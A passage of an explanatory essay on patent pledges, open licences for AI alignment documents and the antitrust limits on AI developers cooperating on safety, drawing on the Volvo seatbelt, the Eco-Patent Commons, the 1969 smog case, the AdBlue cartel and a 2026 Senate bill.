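Other countries took longer. Volvo introduced the belt in the United States in 1963, after crash tests in which it protected people better than the alternatives. In 1967 it presented a study of one year of Volvo collisions in Sweden, which found that belts reduced injuries by about 50–60%. Competitors therefore had both permission to copy the belt and evidence that it worked. From January 1968 a federal rule required lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of most new American cars.

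Many people didn't wear seat belts. *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (1971) examined 160 crashes from General Motors' files in which at least one person wore both the lap and shoulder straps. Of the wearers, 99% had minor injuries or none, but people seldom used the belts, according to the study. In the early 1980s, only about one American driver in seven wore a belt. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring seat belt use.

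Germany's experience shows more clearly what the laws added. New cars had to have belts from 1974, and people had to wear them from 1976, but there was no fine for refusing until August 1984. About 60% of people were wearing belts when Germany introduced the 40-mark fine, and the rate then rose to over 90%. The fine therefore led at least three-quarters of those still not wearing belts to start, 25 years after Volvo sold its first car with the belt.

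The figure of a million lives saved comes from Volvo. Its anniversary press release, reprinted by the Volvo Owners' Club as *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* (2009), gives it as an estimate and says there are no coordinated global statistics. Volvo's history of the belt gives a lower figure, "many hundreds of thousands".

Both figures are estimates of the effect of belts rather than of Volvo's decision to leave the patent unenforced. If Volvo had enforced it, rivals could have paid a royalty, designed around the patent, improved on Griswold and DeHaven's belt, or waited for the patent to expire. Free access can therefore account for only a fraction of the lives saved. It probably saved some by removing a reason for delay, and it let governments require belts without giving one carmaker a monopoly.

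### How a pledge works

A patent owner publishes how an invention works and in return gets a temporary right to stop others from using it. In a pledge, the owner publicly promises not to exercise that right, but still owns the patent and must pay renewal fees to keep it in force. *Green Technology Diffusion* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018) distinguishes pledges, which normally benefit everyone and don't require users to sign anything, from patent pools, which mainly benefit the companies that join.

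Most pledges have conditions. A common one is defensive termination, which lets the owner enforce the patent against a user that sues the owner over other patents.

| Pledge | What people may use the patents for | What can end a user's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Eco-Patent Commons, 2008 | Products and processes with an environmental benefit | Asserting patents against the owner (for fellow members, only environmental patents) |
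| Tesla, 2014 | Electric vehicles and related equipment | Asserting any intellectual property against Tesla or electric-vehicle patents against others, challenging Tesla's patents, or selling imitations |
| Open COVID Pledge, 2020 | Fighting the pandemic | Legal action against the pledging company, or the end of the licence, originally a year after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic over |

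Elon Musk announced Tesla's pledge not to sue anyone who used its technology in good faith in June 2014. The conditions in the table come from Tesla's later definition of good faith. An established carmaker could give up a lot to use the free patents, because it would have to stop enforcing its own rights against Tesla.

Tesla had more success when it offered more than patents. In November 2022 it published the design files for its charging connector, and within about 15 months nearly all the large carmakers selling electric cars in the United States had agreed to adopt it. They mainly wanted access to Tesla's charging network, which the 2014 pledge hadn't offered.

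Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that joined the Open COVID Pledge. Its standard licence covered patents and copyrights but excluded trade secrets. A manufacturer could therefore copy a patented device without fear of a lawsuit, but the inventor didn't have to explain how to make it well.

A company that builds a product on somebody else's patent also needs the promise to last. Pledges to the Eco-Patent Commons were irrevocable and stayed in force even after members left and the scheme closed. In the United States, a patent's buyer generally has to respect existing licences, and courts treat a contract not to sue much like a licence. It is less certain that a buyer must honour a promise made to the public. Tesla dealt with this by promising to sell its patents only to buyers that publicly accept the same pledge.

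An owner can also narrow a loosely worded promise. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna said it wouldn't enforce its COVID-19 patents while the pandemic continued. It limited the promise in March 2022 and sued Pfizer and BioNTech that August.

### The Eco-Patent Commons

The best evidence on whether pledges spread inventions comes from the Eco-Patent Commons. IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched it in January 2008, and nine more companies joined later. Together they pledged 248 patents on 94 inventions, such as ways to treat waste water or clean up polluted soil. The idea was that big companies could share, at little cost, useful environmental patents that fell outside their main business.

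Hall and Helmers (2011), in *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, found that 238 of these patents were about as valuable as their owners' other patents but less valuable than others in the same technologies. They couldn't yet tell whether pledging had increased the patents' use, because they had little more than three years of data following most of the pledges.

The 2018 study had five more years of data. Contreras and colleagues matched 90 pledged inventions with 94 others by year, technology and patent office, and counted how often later patents cited each group. They estimated the effect of pledging as

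(pledged after − pledged before) − (controls after − controls before).

For example, if citations to pledged patents fell by one a year while citations to the controls fell by three, the estimated effect of pledging would be a gain of two citations a year. Contreras and colleagues found no gain. Pledged patents received about 25% fewer citations than the controls before the pledge, and the gap didn't narrow afterwards. In the most precise versions of their model, the estimated change was about 1%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, so they could have missed a small effect.

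Citations miss some uses of a pledged patent, such as when a factory adopts the method without patenting anything. Contreras and colleagues therefore also wrote to inventors whose patents had cited a pledged one. Ten replied, all employees of companies that belonged to the commons, and none had known that the patent they cited was in it.

Interviews with seven of the 13 companies help explain the result. The website listed patents by company instead of by technology, and some of the patent numbers were wrong. The organisers did not make users register, in case that put people off, so members never learned whether anyone used their inventions. Without success stories, even the publicity value faded, and managers found it hard to justify more work. The commons had no paid staff of its own, and its first host lost interest after IBM left that organisation. Nobody pledged a patent after 2011,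 and the scheme closed in 2016. By July 2017 only 17 of the 90 original patents were still active or pending, and owners had let 29 lapse by not paying the fees.

Several interviewees had expected the main users to be in developing countries. But the companies had taken out no patents in low-income countries and only 12 in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, so people in most poor countries could already have used the inventions legally without a pledge. Contreras and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was a lack of training and technical help, because a patent document seldom explains enough to put a complex technology to work.

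This probably explains much of the difference from the seatbelt. A competent car engineer could understand Bohlin's belt from a drawing, and Volvo supplied crash data showing that it worked.

### Promises about secrets

Alignment techniques are more like the waste-water processes, with the added difficulty that developers seem to keep most of them secret instead of patenting them. A patent on a training method is a poor investment for a developer. The developer has to publish the method to get the patent, and then can't see whether rivals are copying it inside their own data centres. The method may also be out of date by the time the patent office grants the patent.

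A promise not to sue over an unpatented secret gives a rival very little. A rival that doesn't know the method can't use it, and trade-secret law doesn't stop a rival that discovers it independently. To pass on something useful, the developer has to explain the method, preferably with code, data and some tacit knowledge.

A pledge is more useful for a method the developer has already published. A rival's engineer who reads about it can't always tell whether the developer has applied for a patent, because patent offices usually keep applications confidential for 18 months. Promising not to enforce any resulting patent would remove that doubt. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively, but it made exceptions for anyone who threatens or sues it, helps others to do so, or harms the company or its users, and the condition about harm is vague enough to worry a competitor's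 lawyers.

Patents on alignment methods and safeguards are hard to identify, because no public count appears to exist and a patent's title may not show that the invention concerns safety. The best-known patent in the field covers a capability, the transformer design behind most language models. Google has held this American patent since 2019. Google's rivals all use transformers, but it isn't known to have sued any of them over the patent. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't seem to keep developers from using one another's published ideas.

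### The licence on Claude's constitution

Copyright matters more than patents for the documents that developers use in alignment. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude's constitution under Creative Commons CC0 1.0, a standard waiver of copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may copy, rewrite or sell the constitution, or train a model on it, without asking or crediting Anthropic. OpenAI had released its Model Spec on the same terms in 2025.

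Copyright protects wording but not ideas, so even without the licence, a rival could have read the constitution and written its own version. The licence saves rivals that work and makes it legally safe to train models on the actual text, as outside researchers have done. The licence doesn't require anyone who improves the document to share the improvements.

CC0 expressly excludes patents and trademarks. A company that trains a model on Anthropic's constitution gets no right to call the model Claude, or to use Anthropic's patented training method if it has one. The licence also doesn't cover the training conversations, reward models or anything else Anthropic kept private. For code, a developer could choose the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers contributors' relevant patents as well as copyright, and ends the patent rights of anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent.

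### The SAIL patent alliance

In April 2026, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Two software companies, Block and Figma, also joined, with eBay and TD Bank as observers. SAIL warned in its launch announcement that some AI patents will end up with firms that exist to enforce them, and said it wanted companies to spend money on research instead of legal disputes (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026).

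SAIL's members license their patents to one another worldwide, without royalties. They can't pass the rights on to others, as CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. SAIL calls itself a patent commons, but it is a club good in the terms used earlier, because non-members get nothing from it.

Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that the licence covers foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and the software that enables them, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for one field.

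Neither SAIL's announcement nor Scherer's article mentions safety inventions, but the licence would cover some of them. A patented way of training a model to be honest would probably qualify, since the licence covers training. A filter that checks requests could count as enabling software or as part of an application, depending on how a company builds it. A safeguard designed for a medical chatbot would probably not be covered.

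Anthropic contributes few patents to the alliance, so they can contain very little of what it knows about alignment. Scherer cites LexisNexis data in which IBM supplies about 60.2% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. SAIL's members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families (sets of patents on one invention) since 2019. Even if all of those qualified, Anthropic's share would be only about 100. The true number is probably far smaller, because just 4.3% of IBM's portfolio and 3% of Microsoft's qualify.

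OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI hadn't joined SAIL by mid-April, and it was still looking for members in late May (Scherer (2026), *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Scherer that membership could "snowball", since each new member makes the shared licence more valuable to the next. SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, which has thousands of members and protects the Linux operating system in a similar way.

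If the alliance grows, it will make lawsuits over foundation models less likely, but members will still have to learn one another's alignment methods from papers or by hiring people. Free licences between rivals can also reduce their incentive to innovate. The US government accused carmakers of using cross-licences on pollution controls to do this.

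## When does cooperation on safety become collusion?

Two AI developers that agree on a price commit a crime under American law. If they agree to delay their next models to allow more time for safety tests, they may be breaking the same law, even if their motives are sincere. But if one publishes a training method and the other uses it, they have not made an agreement. Sharing alignment techniques is usually closer to this last case, although authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of turning technical cooperation into an agreement to hold back improvements.

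### Agreements the law condemns and agreements it weighs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the two main tests that courts apply. Courts condemn some agreements outright (*per se*), chiefly those that fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, and a company can't defend one by showing that it meant well. They judge most other agreements by whether the benefits for competition outweigh the harm (the *rule of reason*). European law similarly separates agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that only have that effect.

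Exchanging information can be illegal too. A company that knows its rival's future prices or release dates can adjust its own without an explicit deal. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic would release nothing before March, it would have less reason to hurry. The US government accused Agri Stats, which runs an information exchange for meat processors, of circulating sensitive data that helped them raise prices and cut output. The case ended in a settlement, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*.

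The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but states and private parties can also sue, so developers can't rely on friendly officials alone. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases and can collect three times their losses if they win.

### Sharing a method and agreeing on a pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so it doesn't apply when a developer publishes a technique on its own. Rivals that exchange techniques privately do have an agreement, but they can defend it because each can use what it receives to build a better product, and each still chooses its own prices, features and release dates. Felstead expects most safety cooperation, such as testing one another's models and sharing incident reports, to survive a legal challenge.

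An agreement to slow down restricts output, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

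The last four rows of the table follow Felstead's analysis of Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| What developers do | Probable treatment under US law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One publishes a technique and others use it | Little risk | There is no agreement |
| Rivals exchange finished techniques | Rule of reason | Each can improve its product and still compete |
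| Rivals exchange planned prices or release dates | High risk | They can coordinate without an explicit deal |
| One pauses by itself after a failed test | Little risk | It acts alone, even if the public is pressing it to pause |
| Several sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Courts may condemn it outright | It restricts output |
| Several promise a shared auditor to pause when any client's model fails | Risky, but easier to defend | The auditor is independent and the test objective |
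| All pause because a law requires it | Lawful | They are obeying the law |

Engineers discussing techniques can end up disclosing their company's plans. An engineer who says that a method will first appear in the next model, and that the model finishes training in May, has revealed roughly when the company will release it. Access to an unreleased model can reveal as much. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this concern may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. A pool could reduce the risk by accepting only methods that a member already uses in a product it sells, though the other members would then get those methods later.

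OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This promise is hard to classify because stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but the other company would presumably have to accept the help. Felstead thinks the resulting deal could count as an illegal restriction of output.

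### The smog case

In 1955 American carmakers signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. Los Angeles had a severe smog problem, and sharing the patents looked likely to help solve it.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition over pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would advertise a better solution than the others had, and that all would announce and install new devices on agreed dates. The government also accused them of delaying particular devices.

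California's experience gives some support to the charge. A 1960 state law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers said they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices, all from outside manufacturers, so controls became compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems. They could evidently move faster than they had said, though this doesn't prove they had agreed to delay.

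No court decided whether the companies had conspired to hold back pollution controls. They settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, and admitted nothing. The decree barred any such conspiracy and required the companies to license the patents in their pool free to anyone who asked. It also restricted their private exchange of unpublished technical information.

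### The AdBlue cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding over how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their involvement, so the facts are better established than in the American case.

The cars sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills, and average fluid consumption. Each could then be fairly sure that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The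 Commission had never before treated an agreement about technical development alone as a cartel.

The Commission told the carmakers that other parts of their cooperation raised no competition concerns: standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid, and developing a shared software platform for dosing it. The software could help every company clean its exhaust, whereas the deal on tank sizes limited how much cleaning any of them would do.

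### When sharing removes the reward for doing better

Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone, but the car's buyer gets little of that benefit, so carmakers' main commercial reason to improve it was to get ahead of rivals. The alleged smog agreement removed that reason. Alignment methods that prevent rare catastrophes also mostly benefit people other than the buyer, so the commercial incentive to improve them likewise depends mainly on competition.

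In the earlier three-developer example, splitting the cost of a technique worked because the technique saved each developer 40. Suppose the technique still costs 60 but saves each of them only 5, because outsiders would bear most of the harm. Each would pay 20 to save 5, so a pool run for its members' benefit would reject the project. Now suppose that being the only developer with the technique is worth 70, perhaps because a regulator is about to require something like it. A developer working alone would gain 5 + 70 − 60 = 15, so it would go ahead. But if the three had promised never to get ahead of one another on safety, none of them would develop the technique.

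Pooling finished techniques doesn't have this effect by itself, as long as members can still profit from doing better. They should be free to adopt a method as early as they like, tell customers about it and do other safety research on their own. Agreed dates for introducing safeguards would be a warning sign, as would any promise not to exceed a common standard, including one set by the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

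Outsiders can also make it harder for a pool's members to collude. California could compel carmakers to act in 1964 because other manufacturers had built working devices. University groups and small companies could play the same role in alignment if they can read the methods, so a commons open to everyone is less prone to collusion than a members' pool.

### Shelters for research and for cyber threats

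Congress has already protected some cooperation between rivals. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a venture also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of three times that amount.

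The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so a joint laboratory for honesty training would probably qualify. It doesn't cover dividing up markets or restricting how members sell their products, and Felstead doubts that it covers a development pause. The act also generally excludes agreements that limit members' other research, which are among the surest ways to turn a research pool into a cartel.

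The act's guarantee applies to people who make or perform a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this makes the act a poor fit for urgent security work, because researchers who spot a shared weakness often can't wait for a formal agreement. The contract requirement matters less for a pool of alignment techniques, whose members would want a contract anyway to settle who may use which techniques.

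The other precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defensive measures against one, for cybersecurity purposes. Twenty months earlier, in 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC had stated that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct the legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Their statement reassured companies about enforcement by the agencies but didn't protect them from private lawsuits. The Act's exemption easily covers a warning about stolen login details, but probably not a method for training a model not to deceive its users. The law also needs periodic renewal, and Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political objections were helping to delay a long-term extension.

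### Do developers need a waiver?

Felstead proposes building on both laws. Congress could amend the research act to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, provided they are transparent, limited in time and open to review. It could also model an exemption for AI risks on the cybersecurity law.

The agencies could act sooner by replacing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines treated joint research as safe if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that this condition would help frontier developers. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, which would set out conduct the agencies promise not to challenge.

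In September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and that government mediation would help. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenAI can compare test methods with its rivals under existing law but would run a real legal risk by agreeing with them on how fast to train.

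There is some evidence that the law discourages cooperation. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training on a rival model's answers), and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This caution reflects what the companies' lawyers feared, which may be more than a court would forbid. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

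A developer can publish a finished technique without an agreement with anyone, so fear of antitrust law can't explain why it keeps the technique secret. At most, that fear explains why rivals avoid discussing unpublished methods. An antitrust waiver would therefore do little to make a company share methods it withholds for commercial reasons.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Banks and Schiff introduced their bill on July 23, 2026. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), protects two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk, and they could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The listed risks are:

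- theft, copying or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or control it
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates such a danger or benefits one of the four countries

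The fourth item covers some alignment techniques because it expressly includes deceptive behaviour by an AI. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so developers could share nearly every part of a method that keeps a model from deceiving its overseers. A method that only reduces flattery would probably fall outside the bill.

Even a method that qualifies could be hard to protect, so the bill suits warnings about attacks better than training recipes. A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. Companies that receive information must also have controls that limit other uses. But a recipe that makes an agent more honest usually makes it a better product too. DeepSeek, for example, had a commercial reason to adopt Constitutional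 AI.

Within days, the sponsors widened the proposal's protection for delays. The amendment to the defence bill that Schiff filed on July 13, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), exempted exchanges of information for coordinating a delay. The later bill also exempts the agreement to delay, but its express ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to the part on information sharing. A delay would still have to be solely for safety, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop one that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. But the bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and it keeps companies' notices to the Justice Department secret from the public.

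Senator Adam Schiff's office lists Google and several AI safety groups as supporters of the bill, but not Anthropic or OpenAI (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The Just Security article also supports the bill, but its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors on it.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Neither that exemption nor the separate bill appears to have become law by early December. An American exemption would still leave the companies subject to European competition law.

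### The consumers' suit

On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The consumers want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer to coordinate and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal danger, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

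The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement. Companies may separately conclude that slower development is wise, and American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, so calling for rules on pace isn't illegal in itself. The plaintiffs can also cite OpenAI's disclosure that it was already working with two rivals, but working together on safety isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. The court doesn't appear to have decided the case by early December.

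Amodei asked publicly whether the law allowed a kind of cooperation, and the plaintiffs are using the question against his company. Even a weak suit could lead other executives to keep their legal doubts private or avoid discussing cooperation at all.

### Critics and antitrust experts

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Washington Monthly). The Trump administration has also attacked the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Law360). This objection applies most strongly to a coordinated slowdown, which could protect today's leaders from newcomers, and much less to publishing a technique that newcomers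 can use.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. The Chamber says the panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the experts most often answered that Congress shouldn't create an antitrust exemption but that agency guidance would help. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, and at least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber printed the answers without names or totals, so they give only a rough idea of expert opinion. If these experts see no need for an exemption even for delays, they would presumably see less need for one covering shared techniques.

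Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments can authorise cooperation on AI safety without waiting for Congress. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't reach private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. California could in principle approve a pool of safety methods this way, but it would need officials who understood the methods well enough to supervise the pool.

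Several of the Chamber's experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. These letters often take months, which is too slow for a warning about an attack. The founders of a pool of finished alignment techniques could wait that long, and could submit their rules on adoption dates, outside research and membership before the first exchange.
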